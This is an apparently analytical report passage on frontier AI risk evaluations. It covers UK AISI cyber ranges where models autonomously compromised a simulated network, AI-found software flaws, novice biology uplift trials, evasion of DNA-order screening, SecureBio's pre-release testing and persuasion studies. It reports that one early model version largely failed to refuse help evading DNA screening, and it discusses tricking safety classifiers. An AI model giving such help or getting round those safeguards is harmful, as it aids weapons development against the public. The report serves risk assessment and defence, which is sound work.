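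These ranges had no active defences. AISI notes that they also had no penalty for setting off alerts, so an agent had no reason to avoid doing so.

AISI increasingly sees hacking ability as a by-product of general improvements in autonomy and programming, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. If so, any company that builds a very good programming agent will probably also have built a capable hacker, even if it left hacking out of the training.

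### Zero Energy

After April, AISI built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. On 1 December, AISI announced that two models had solved it (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range*, 2026).

Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the American security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber security agency, helped review the design. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections, a dedicated workstation for administrators, protected internal traffic and security software on individual machines. The agent has to gain administrative control of the research section and prove it by recovering a particular credential. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber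 range* describes the technical report in detail.

AISI gave the models this goal and no hints. Unlike in its earlier ranges, it had not planted a route for them to find.

| Model and release | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 11 of 12 (an infrastructure fault ended the other) | 42.6 hours | \$429 |
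| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | \$168 |

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about \$50. Both Astra models cost roughly \$10 or \$11 an hour to run, so the newer one was cheaper almost entirely because it finished sooner.

Twelve successes in 12 runs are good evidence of reliability on this network, since a model with a 78% success rate would do this well only about one time in 20. But all 12 runs were on the same network, so they are much weaker evidence of how many other networks the model could take over. The success-or-failure scoring also doesn't show how close GPT-5.6 Sol came to succeeding. It may have been stuck at a single obstacle, in which case a modest improvement in ability could explain the jump from no successes to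 12 out of 12.

How the models worked may matter as much as their score. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, drawing on cryptography and on detailed knowledge of operating systems. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. It is much less plausible that a model is repeating published solutions, a reasonable suspicion in other security tests, when the designers planted no solution and the model had to do its own research. AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models.

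AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that cyber capabilities advanced faster in 2026 than AISI forecast, even though it kept raising its forecasts during the year. Random errors would be too high about as often as too low, so repeated underestimates suggest that AISI's methods were missing something and that its next forecast might also be too low.

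The results on the two ranges show that models' hacking ability improved quickly. Before April, no publicly released model had finished The Last Ones, and GPT-6 Astra, released five months later, finished Zero Energy in every uninterrupted run. These results alone don't give a rate of progress, because there is no common scale for comparing the ranges' difficulty. The Last Ones had a planned route and weak defences, while Zero Energy had neither.

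### What Zero Energy left out

The models began in a better position than AISI intended. A misconfigured router let them reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the machines on the network's edge, although they still had no login credentials. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI's researchers, who call this a position of "assumed compromise". Security testers often choose to start this way because they assume somebody will get in eventually. The result is therefore evidence of what the models can do once they have reached a network's internal systems, but little evidence of whether they could get that far. AISI plans to strengthen the isolation in the next version and test the models from both outside and inside the network.

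AISI had also turned off some Windows protections, including one that guards login secrets, because they did not work well on the simulated machines. The software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. Either gap might have made the attack easier, but the effect on the results is unknown. Repeating the test with the protections on and the software up to date would resolve much of that uncertainty.

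The goal was also narrow. Recovering an administrator's credential is a serious breach, but a criminal would still have to steal something valuable or disrupt the business, and then profit without getting caught.

The lack of a security team is a more serious limitation. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines, but no person or AI system was watching for intrusions or responding to them. If a security team had a 5% chance of noticing an intruder in any given hour, an attack that took 42.6 hours would have an 11% chance of finishing unnoticed, compared with 45% for one that took 15.4 hours and 76% for one that took 5.3 hours. The 5% is invented, and an agent in a hurry may set off more alarms, but the calculation shows that faster models are harder to stop as well as cheaper to run.

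Many real security teams may also be easy to evade. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) describes exercises in which human testers from the American cyber security agency CISA took over the networks of two organisations that run critical infrastructure. Only one of the two security teams detected and contained the initial intrusion. Two organisations are far too few to estimate how often defenders fail, but the exercises are a reason not to assume that a human team would have stopped the models. However, the testers were skilled at avoiding detection, and nobody has shown that the Astra models can do this in a network where an alarm has consequences.

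AISI ran the tests with the models' cyber safeguards disabled, which is the right way to measure ability because refusals would hide it. An ordinary OpenAI customer would not get the same results, because they would have to get past the model's refusals and OpenAI's monitoring, and might lose their account before finishing.

Other features of the range could have made it easier or harder to attack than a real company. It was small and ran entirely on the company's own machines, whereas most organisations now rely on cloud services for identity and security. Those services could block an attack, or mistakes in their settings could let one through. The range also had no real users to deceive and none of the forgotten old systems that build up in a large organisation. A smaller, tidier network is easier for an intruder to understand but contains fewer mistakes to exploit.

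In some respects, the test probably understated what the models can do. AISI gave them no internet access, so they could not look anything up. It describes the results as a minimum and thinks better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide could improve them. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, which may be the more urgent question. A skilled person could take over whenever an agent got stuck, and could supply the initial access that the models got through the router fault.

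### The National Cyber Security Centre's reading

The NCSC published its own assessment, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), on the same day. In it, deputy chief technology officer Peter Haigh warned every organisation to reconsider its risks. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* quotes him as saying that the test results do not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, and provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

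Haigh goes somewhat further than the test results, saying it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British companies' networks without human help, given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees. He adds that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

This is a judgment, not a measurement, and Haigh did not estimate the share. But the NCSC sees many real networks, which AISI's range can't represent, and the claim is fairly modest, since it would be true even if the models could take over only the worst-defended companies. Zero Energy makes that easy to believe, because the models succeeded against stronger defences than those companies have. However, the models started inside the network, which leaves some doubt about how they would get in.

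The NCSC had expected something like this, though in more conditional terms, in an earlier assessment of the period to 2027. It saw a "realistic possibility" that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers if defences did not improve. It thought AI tools were highly likely to make intrusion possible for more states and other groups, and that a divide would almost certainly open between systems that kept pace with AI-enabled threats and a large number that did not. Haigh now advises organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

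His practical advice is mostly familiar. Organisations should disconnect systems that don't need the internet, protect administrators' accounts, watch continuously for intruders, keep tested backups and practise recovering from an attack. They should take old systems offline if they can't repair or monitor them. The hardest step is fixing flaws within hours instead of days. A large technology company may manage that, but a hospital first has to check that an update won't stop its equipment working.

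### Unknown flaws in real software

A simulated network contains ordinary commercial software, but its designers decide how to arrange it and what counts as success. Another kind of test measures whether a model can find flaws that the makers of real products don't know about. Security specialists call such a flaw a zero-day, because the maker has had no days to fix it.

Anthropic says that Mythos Preview can find zero-days and turn them into working attacks. According to NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, the model has found thousands of serious flaws, including some in major operating systems. That total is hard to interpret by itself because it depends on who decides which flaws are serious and how many reports are mistaken. Confirmed repairs are better evidence because each one is a check by someone other than the AI developer, and a software maker has no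 reason to fix a flaw that doesn't exist.

The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges that require a model to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

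GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better with each level up to hard. Either there are too few challenges for these differences to mean much, or the labels do not match what models find difficult. The second explanation would fit the uneven abilities these systems show elsewhere. It would also mean that a model that fails an easy task might still pass harder ones.

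GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy in every run that finished, but it solved none of the elite challenges. These results are compatible because a network consists of many programs, accounts and connections, and an intruder needs only one route through them, while someone attacking a single well-protected product has far fewer options. However, OpenAI's experts saw the same model break a well-protected browser and operating system, so its success against the hardest products may depend on how long it works and how much help it gets.

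Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 59% on simulated attacks that require planning and recovery from mistakes, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On a third set of challenges, which tests narrower skills, GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 at least once. Counting a single success is reasonable for finding flaws, where failed attempts have few consequences for the attacker, but too generous for the parts of an attack that take place inside a victim's network.

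The overlap between separate searches can be used to check Withers's claim that the supply of flaws in complex programs is effectively inexhaustible. Suppose one search of a program finds 100 flaws, a second finds 80, and 40 appear in both. The second search found 40% of the first one's flaws. If it also found 40% of all the program's flaws, there are about 200 in total, and defenders could hope to fix most of them. If only two flaws appeared in both searches, the estimate would be 4,000. This method assumes the searches are independent. Two copies of one model would tend to find the same flaws, so the estimate would be too low.

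A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, argues against treating Mythos Preview as an isolated breakthrough. OpenAI had already introduced a specialised model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, and the Chinese company 360 Digital Security Group had reported significant progress with its own system for finding flaws. The commentary predicts that if attackers and defenders end up with comparable tools, the advantage will go to whoever is better at what people can still add, such as niche skills, operations against physical equipment, and recruiting insiders. That is plausible, but it assumes defenders can repair flaws as fast as AI finds them.

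### Open-weight models

AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tests as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an estimated six to ten months.

Haigh uses a slightly shorter lag of four to six months and expects open-weight models with cyber capabilities comparable to Astra's during 2027. If the lag is four to seven months, as AISI estimates, an open-weight equivalent of GPT-6 Astra would appear between January and April 2027, and an equivalent of GPT-6.2 Astra between March and June.

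These dates are uncertain. AISI warned that its finding does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and the Astra models have advanced further since. Open-weight developers might lack the computing power or training methods behind those jumps, which would increase the lag. But the lag had been shrinking, and defenders would be unwise to assume that it will grow.

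AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards. If an equivalent model were released with open weights, attackers could run it that way too, which would make AISI's test conditions more realistic. They would still need suitable hardware, a way into the network and a way to avoid its defenders. GPT-6.2 Astra processed 73 million tokens (the fragments of text that language models read and write) in its median run. That is a lot for a home computer, but attackers could rent larger machines.

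A head start of four to seven months is enough for defenders to find and fix many flaws in software that is still maintained, but it is shorter than the year between annual security reviews.

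## Trials and tests of help with biological and chemical weapons

Evaluators can let an AI attack a simulated network, but they can't ask volunteers to build a biological weapon. They have to test something safer and judge how closely it resembles building a weapon. The right test depends on whom the AI is helping. A novice would probably try to make a known biological or chemical agent, and would struggle with the laboratory work. Experts can already do that work, but they might use AI to design something new. Developers distinguish roughly the same two groups in their thresholds. OpenAI's High level and Anthropic's CB-1 concern people with basic training, and the levels above them mainly concern experts.

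The main trials have studied novices, who far outnumber experts. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* explains that people who want to carry out a biological attack seldom have the expertise and resources to do it. An AI model that supplied the expertise would make an attack easier for them.

### How an uplift trial works

Researchers recruit people without relevant training and randomly divide them into two groups. One group can use AI and the internet, and the control group can use only the internet. Both groups get the same tasks and the same amount of time. Random assignment tends to spread talent and diligence evenly, so a large difference between the groups probably comes from the AI. The control group matters because a novice who succeeds with a chatbot might have done just as well with a search engine.

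Participants work on proxy tasks, which are harmless but need the same skills as the dangerous ones. They might write a plan, answer questions about failed experiments or grow ordinary cells. Physical tasks resemble the real work more closely, but a trial that uses them needs a laboratory for weeks or months.

The usual measure of uplift is the success rate with AI divided by the success rate without it. A ratio of 1 means AI made no difference, and 2 means it doubled the success rate. Careful researchers register their main measure in advance, so they can't pick the most striking result afterwards. They also keep the people judging the results from knowing which participants used AI.

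### Early trials on paper

In January 2024, RAND and OpenAI each published a study in which people worked on planning or information-gathering tasks for a biological attack, with or without a language model. Neither study found that the models, which are now long obsolete, improved performance by more than chance could explain.

Anthropic got a more worrying result in 2025, when its trials found notable uplift in novices' ability to work out how to acquire a biological weapon, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). That result contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4. But Zhang and colleagues note that earlier uplift studies were extremely small, with perhaps eight to ten participants. If ten people were split evenly between a group with AI and a group without it, and four succeeded,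 luck alone would put at least three of the four in the AI group about a quarter of the time. Written plans are also a limited test, because a grader can check whether a plan is complete but not whether its author could carry it out.

### 153 novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of physical laboratory work so far. Active Site, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to the AI group and 76 to the internet-only group.

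For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants spent four hours a day in a laboratory. Their five tasks together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, although the virus in the trial was harmless. The organisers told them what to achieve but not how. Participants had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and they could try each task as often as they liked. The AI group could use the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the separate filters that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

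The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group and five in the internet-only group did so.

| Result | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell-growing task, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

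Only the last difference is statistically significant, and it could easily be luck, because the researchers compared four tasks in two ways. But other results also suggest that AI helped a little. The AI group completed the cell-growing task about six days sooner on average and was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. The 21 steps are much weaker evidence than they seem, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the early ones, so an early lead tends to persist.

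Because so few people completed the core tasks, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They decided to do this after seeing the data. They estimated that AI makes novices about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have made them a quarter less likely to succeed or more than twice as likely.

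A modest benefit at each step could still add up. Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI points out in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that someone with a 50% chance at each of seven steps has less than a 1% chance of completing them all. She argues that AI help with some of the steps would leave the overall chance extremely low. But if AI made success 1.4 times as likely at every step, raising each chance to 70%, the overall chance would be about 8%, roughly ten times as high. In the trial, the AI group did slightly worse on the full sequence, but only nine people completed it, which is too few to rule out such an effect.

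### What the trial could not detect

Hong and colleagues' trial found no significant difference, but it may have missed a real one. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Specialists and skilled forecasters, surveyed separately, expected 12% and 27%. The tasks were much harder than expected, and with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. One or two lucky participants could swing the result, according to Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* The trial is therefore good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not transform novices' abilities, but weak evidence that they made no difference.

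It is even weaker evidence about the models of late 2026. Participants mostly used models such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, and GPT-5 arrived only towards the end. Those models often gave bad advice. In the DNA task, the AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner, but it was no more likely to ask for the right ones because the models frequently named the wrong sequences and materials. Joe Torres, a senior author of the study, told Hindustan Times in *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

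Researchers from RAND and SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests AI models for biological risks, later reviewed the participants' conversations with the models. Their analysis, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), also found frequent mistakes. It describes how a mid-2025 model recommended the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong way to join them, whereas a 2026 model got both right. It also reports that accuracy rose between those generations.

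Many of the participants who failed were following wrong advice, so a newer model that gives correct advice would remove one cause of failure. Nobody knows how many more would have succeeded with such a model, because they would still have needed the skill to follow its advice. On the cell-growing task, the models already gave participants usable step-by-step instructions, but the benefit was still modest.

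The trial also made some things easier than they would be for an attacker. Hong and colleagues provided a working laboratory and the materials, and participants did not have to combine the separate tasks into one process. Olvera adds that the virus was simpler than influenza and that the trial did not cover the use of a weapon, which presents further engineering problems. But an attacker could study at home, work for longer than eight weeks and ask other people for help, none of which the participants could do.

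### How a model can beat experts and barely help a novice

The models that produced disappointing results in the laboratory had already beaten specialists in written tests. The best-known of these tests, SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, has 322 questions about what has gone wrong in an experiment and how to fix it. Three dozen leading experts answered portions of it and averaged 22%. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties, according to a METR post by a researcher who worked on the laboratory trial.

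Both findings can be true because the test leaves out much of what a novice has to do. Someone who understands the experiment wrote each question and included the details that matter. A novice whose experiment has failed may not know which details matter, or may not even notice the failure. An expert can often tell when the model gives a wrong answer, but a novice may spend a week following it. Even a model that outscores every expert can get a large share of hard questions wrong, and a long procedure gives it many chances to make a mistake.

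Zhang and colleagues measured part of this gap by giving novices biology problems to solve on a computer. Ten people without a scientific background worked through written questions, with AI on some and without it on others. Another 47, who had technical training and could program, mostly did one longer task each. Across eight sets of problems, novices were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores.

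On several of the tests, participants had to pick out every correct statement from a list of four to ten, so someone guessing would be right at most about one time in 16. When the control group scores that low, a moderate gain produces a large ratio. The comparison with experts is uneven, because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI, while novices had ample time. A few participants recognised questions that were available online.

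AI models working alone often did better than novices using them. On the virology test, novices with AI scored 28%, according to Hindustan Times, while the latest models score between 55% and 61% by themselves. The two figures come from different generations of models, so comparing them exaggerates the gap, but Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern within their own study. People overruled good answers, asked poor questions or failed to use the best model. These mistakes probably offer only temporary protection, because users are getting more practice and an AI agent that works through a problem itself depends less on the skill of the person who started it.

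### Hands and judgment

The laboratory trial also tested how far a lack of tacit knowledge holds novices back. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera argues that this lack is the main obstacle to making a biological weapon. Instructions have been available for decades, but biologists learn to carry them out by failing repeatedly while someone more experienced supervises. Even pipetting, the transfer of small amounts of liquid, takes students many attempts to get right. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), written by scientists at SecureBio, replies that the simplest route to misuse requires only foundational laboratory skills. It also argues that biosecurity professionals rely too much on the inexperience of potential attackers.

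Both sides can cite evidence from the trial. Beginners found pipetting so difficult that on the second day the organisers added an easier standard to let more people move on. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, presumably because videos show the hand movements. Over the eight weeks, the people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

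Growing cells proved easier than specialists had expected. People usually learn to keep cells uncontaminated and to recognise healthy ones by working beside a mentor, but 55% of the novices succeeded using only the internet. Some tacit skills therefore seem to be much easier to learn alone than experts assume, perhaps because experts never had to learn them that way. The novices failed mostly at assembling DNA and producing the virus. Assembling DNA depends heavily on choosing the right sequences and materials, which is the kind of problem that AI models are getting better at.

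Jia and colleagues are therefore probably right that inexperience alone is a weak defence. It is still some defence, because only about one participant in 17 completed even the core tasks, despite being given the materials, the equipment and unlimited attempts. Tacit skill is better treated as several barriers, some of which AI may be able to remove and others not.

### Evidence on newer models

No comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models is public, so the evidence about them is indirect. According to Hindustan Times, AISI reported in December 2025 that major models could reliably write protocols for making viruses and bacteria from genetic fragments. That month, two RAND scientists showed that commercially available models could help with an especially difficult stage of assembling a virus's genetic material. These results suggest that models have the relevant knowledge, but they don't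 show what a novice would do with it.

AI agents still seem to be weak at choosing what to do after an experiment. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) took 20 decisions from the records of laboratories working on drug discovery and genomics. They gave AI agents everything the scientists had known at the time and asked them to choose the next step. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the grading criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The agents were good at interpreting earlier experiments but rarely chose the right next one.

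A one-sentence hint was often enough to show that the agents had the necessary knowledge. This makes them more useful to a trained scientist, who can supply the hint, than to a novice, who can't. The company that made the benchmark, Gamow Labs, is looking for partners to work on this problem, and each agent tried each task only once. Still, the result fits the general pattern that today's models help people more if they already know roughly what they are doing. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that experts in neighbouring fields may benefit in particular, because AI can fill the gaps between their own discipline and another. A chemist or a software engineer who works with biological data may therefore be a more realistic concern than someone with no scientific training.

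In November 2026, the AI developer Reflection published a small trial of its new model, Beam, in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Novices wrote a plan for reconstructing a virus, and graders checked it for 14 elements that a successful laboratory protocol would need. Nobody did any laboratory work. Reflection compared Beam with Kimi K3, an open-weight model, to find out whether releasing Beam would add to the help already available. That comparison is reasonable for a release decision, but it can't show how much either model helps novices beyond what the internet already offers. The results were not statistically significant, and one participant's score was far from the rest. Reflection nevertheless concludes that neither model gives novices material help, a much stronger claim than the trial can support. The company says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable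 models.

None of these trials involved chemical weapons. There is much less public evidence about AI's help with chemical weapons, and conclusions from biology don't automatically apply to them, because making a toxic chemical requires different skills and materials from growing an organism.

### AI that designs new biological and chemical agents

For experts, the main concern is design. A specialised model trained on DNA or proteins can propose sequences that do not exist in nature, much as a language model composes a new sentence. These models are usually much smaller than frontier models, and scientists use them to look for medicines.

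In the most striking result, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used the DNA models Evo 1 and Evo 2 to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen of the designs became working viruses that infected and killed *E. coli*, Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports. Earlier tools had altered parts of a genome, but this was the first time AI had helped to write a whole one that worked. Viruses of this kind can't infect people, and doctors hope to use them against infections that resist antibiotics.

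The experiment shows that AI can design a functioning virus, but it also relied on an experienced team and one of the smallest and best-understood viruses in biology. The team built about 300 designs to find the 16 that worked, and could test each one safely and quickly on a dish of bacteria. Someone trying to design a virus that harms people would have no such test, and a model that is right one time in 19 is of little use to anyone who can't tell which designs work. The makers of Evo had also left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data. This precaution is sensible, but it depends on every developer taking it. Hindustan Times points out that a fairly small model can do this sort of design if it is trained on good biological data, so safeguards at a few large AI companies would not cover it.

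*Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (2022) describes a similar, older demonstration in chemistry. Fabio Urbina and colleagues at an American drug company normally used their software to find useful molecules and avoid toxic ones. When they had it search for toxic ones instead, it proposed about 40,000 candidates in less than six hours, including known chemical weapons and many molecules that were new to them.

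The researchers did not make any of these molecules, so the toxicity of the new ones is only predicted. A list of candidates is also of limited use to an attacker, who could choose an existing weapon instead and would still have to produce the chemical in either case. The experiment is better evidence that such a tool is easy to misuse. The researchers needed no new technology, and they said they had hardly considered the possibility before a conference asked them to. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) gives the underlying reason: a system that can identify a harmful biological mechanism may also be able to identify a therapy. Developers therefore can't remove the dangerous ability without losing some of the useful one.

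### Screening orders for DNA

Most laboratories buy DNA from companies that make it to order. Many of these companies use software to compare each order with known dangerous sequences, and they investigate any match. This screening is one of the few chances to stop an attack regardless of what the attacker has learned from AI. But the software flags sequences that resemble known dangerous ones, and AI can redesign a protein so that its sequence looks different while its function may stay the same.

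A team led by Microsoft scientists tested this weakness and published the results in *Science* in 2025. They used AI tools to generate tens of thousands of variants of proteins of concern and ran them through several screening programs, some of which missed many of the variants. The team told the programs' makers before publishing, and after updates the programs caught, on average, about 97% of the variants that seemed most likely to work. Nobody made the proteins, so it is unknown how many would have been dangerous.

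This precedent is encouraging because the defenders found the gap first and closed most of it within months. But general-purpose AI agents have since become good at the same kind of problem. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that agents did better than the median human expert in tests of designing DNA fragments, evading order screening and automating laboratory work. Screening software therefore needs repeated testing against new models, as companies test their networks. According to a *Science* report listed in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, the United States has also imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, which biosecurity experts have praised with reservations.

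### SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra

The most detailed outside assessment of a current model is SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), published on 2 December. OpenAI gave SecureBio access to the model on 26 October, about three weeks before its release. SecureBio tested several versions, including one without any biological safeguards.

Tests found no step change in GPT-6.2 Astra's biological ability. It scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, roughly three points more than GPT-6 Astra and almost three times the experts' 21.6%. It improved slightly on a test about human pathogens but did worse than earlier models on tests of molecular biology and highly specialised knowledge. On a test of evading DNA-order screening, it scored 69.8%, compared with 72.8% for GPT-6 Astra. It was strong at reproducing published biological AI tools from the papers describing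 them, and some of its versions outperformed the originals.

Small changes in these scores no longer reveal much about danger. In April 2026, SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 exceeded every expert score on its knowledge tests. The main obstacles to making a weapon are probably planning, judgment and physical work, which question-based tests don't measure.

OpenAI trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and also uses separate filters, called classifiers, that can block a conversation. SecureBio's most important finding was that one of the early versions it received, which had its classifiers disabled, refused only 2.1% of requests to help evade DNA screening. Previous models had refused all of them under the same conditions. Sometimes the model replaced the dangerous material with something harmless and then helped, but SecureBio warns that the same help could apply to harmful material.

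SecureBio told OpenAI about the flaw, and before the model's release OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. Every version with the full safeguards had blocked all the requests. The flaw still mattered because somebody may trick the classifiers, and OpenAI can turn them off for approved researchers. In either case, the early version would seldom have refused these requests.

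A model with a perfect score on one test may still answer questions it should refuse. On BioTIER, a broader SecureBio test that mixes dangerous and innocent biology questions, the best models refuse more than 90% of the high-risk ones. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of them and answered 99% of the innocent ones, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, which used models from 2025, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the safeguards.

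SecureBio depends on AI companies for early access, and it sometimes asks them to cover its costs, although it says payment never depends on the results. The report on GPT-6.2 Astra is some evidence of its independence, because it made public a failure that OpenAI might have preferred to fix quietly.

### Whether GPT-6.2 Astra could help experts

OpenAI and outside testers looked for abilities that would matter to a trained scientist. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes parts of OpenAI's account. In one of OpenAI's own tests, the model had to predict the outcomes of 21 unpublished experiments by seven academics. In another, it had to invent new methods for problems in computational biology, and graders judged its solutions for accuracy and novelty. OpenAI describes both tests as exploratory.

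Sequitur Research, the firm whose findings of large improvements conflicted with OpenAI's own tests, had the model run several weeks of laboratory work in simulation. Working with harmless organisms and without human guidance, the model designed the experiment, operated virtual instruments, handled samples and recovered from mistakes. The length of the task may explain part of the disagreement, because a model can stop improving at answering questions while still getting much better at long tasks. AI agents have shown this pattern in programming and hacking. But the simulation assumed an advanced and well-equipped laboratory, and OpenAI says there is not yet a threshold that would indicate a worrying result.

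OpenAI also invited two leading experts in pandemic science to see whether a version of the model without safeguards would produce ideas for new biological threats. They judged that it "struggles to combine known biological concepts" in creative ways. OpenAI is withholding the details because publishing them could draw attention to dangerous ideas. The secrecy is justified, but it means other scientists can't check the experts' judgment.

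The verdict also applies mainly to novices, because the two experts used short, open-ended requests to imitate someone without specialised knowledge who is looking for an idea. These requests were a good test of whether the model would give a novice a new threat, but they provide little evidence of what an expert could achieve by working with the model for weeks, correcting its mistakes and supplying the kind of hints that improved agents' performance in *LabBench*. The Critical level in OpenAI's framework is largely about such experts.

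Better reporting would make such tests easier to interpret. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard under which developers would disclose what each chemical or biological test measures, how they ran it and how the result affected their decisions. But the largest gap is the lack of a trial with experts, which better reporting would not fill. Researchers could give trained biologists a harmless design problem, randomly assign some of them to work with AI, and have a laboratory test the resulting designs. Such a trial might need fewer participants than the one with novices, because a far larger share of them would finish.

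## Persuasion experiments and scaled influence operations

Researchers can study persuasion by having an AI argue with volunteers and measuring whether the volunteers change their minds. This can be done without harming anyone, so the test can be closer to the real threat than a laboratory trial that substitutes a harmless virus for a dangerous one. These experiments show that AI is now better at written persuasion than highly skilled people. They are weaker evidence of whether a covert campaign could shift a whole country's opinion, because researchers pay participants to read and reply, while a campaign has to get people's attention first.

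### What an influence operation needs

An influence operation needs content, accounts that look like real people, an audience, and a way to find out what works. AI makes content almost free in any major language. It also makes accounts cheaper to run, since a language model can give each one a consistent personality and keep it active for months. But platforms may demand a phone number or proof of identity, which a language model can't provide just by generating text.

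AI helps influence operations much less with reaching and persuading people than with producing posts. A campaign can publish a hundred times as many posts, but people have no more time to read them. AI agents can use likes and replies to adjust the next message, though a popular post may not have changed anyone's mind.

Russia's Internet Research Agency ran fake American accounts on Twitter in 2016. One percent of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) cites this case as an example of the limits of human labour, which AI could remove. It adds that the agency also wanted to spread distrust, so the operation may not have failed entirely. A sceptic could reply that the agency had plenty of content but few readers outside a small group, and that cheaper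 content wouldn't solve this problem.

### What makes conversational AI persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments in which 19 language models argued with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. AISI ran the experiments with several universities, and *Science* published the results (AISI, *How do AI models persuade?*).

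Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it for an average of nine minutes with a model instructed to change their opinion, and then rated their agreement again. The persuasive effect averaged 9.4 points, measured as the difference between their final ratings and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

Having a conversation with GPT-4.5 changed people's opinions 52% more than reading a 200-word message written by the same model. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect on their opinions remained.

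The researchers varied the models, their training and their instructions to find out what made them persuasive. They also used AI to check 466,769 of the models' factual claims, and compared a sample of its verdicts with those of professional fact-checkers.

| Change | Effect on persuasion, in points | Effect on the share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
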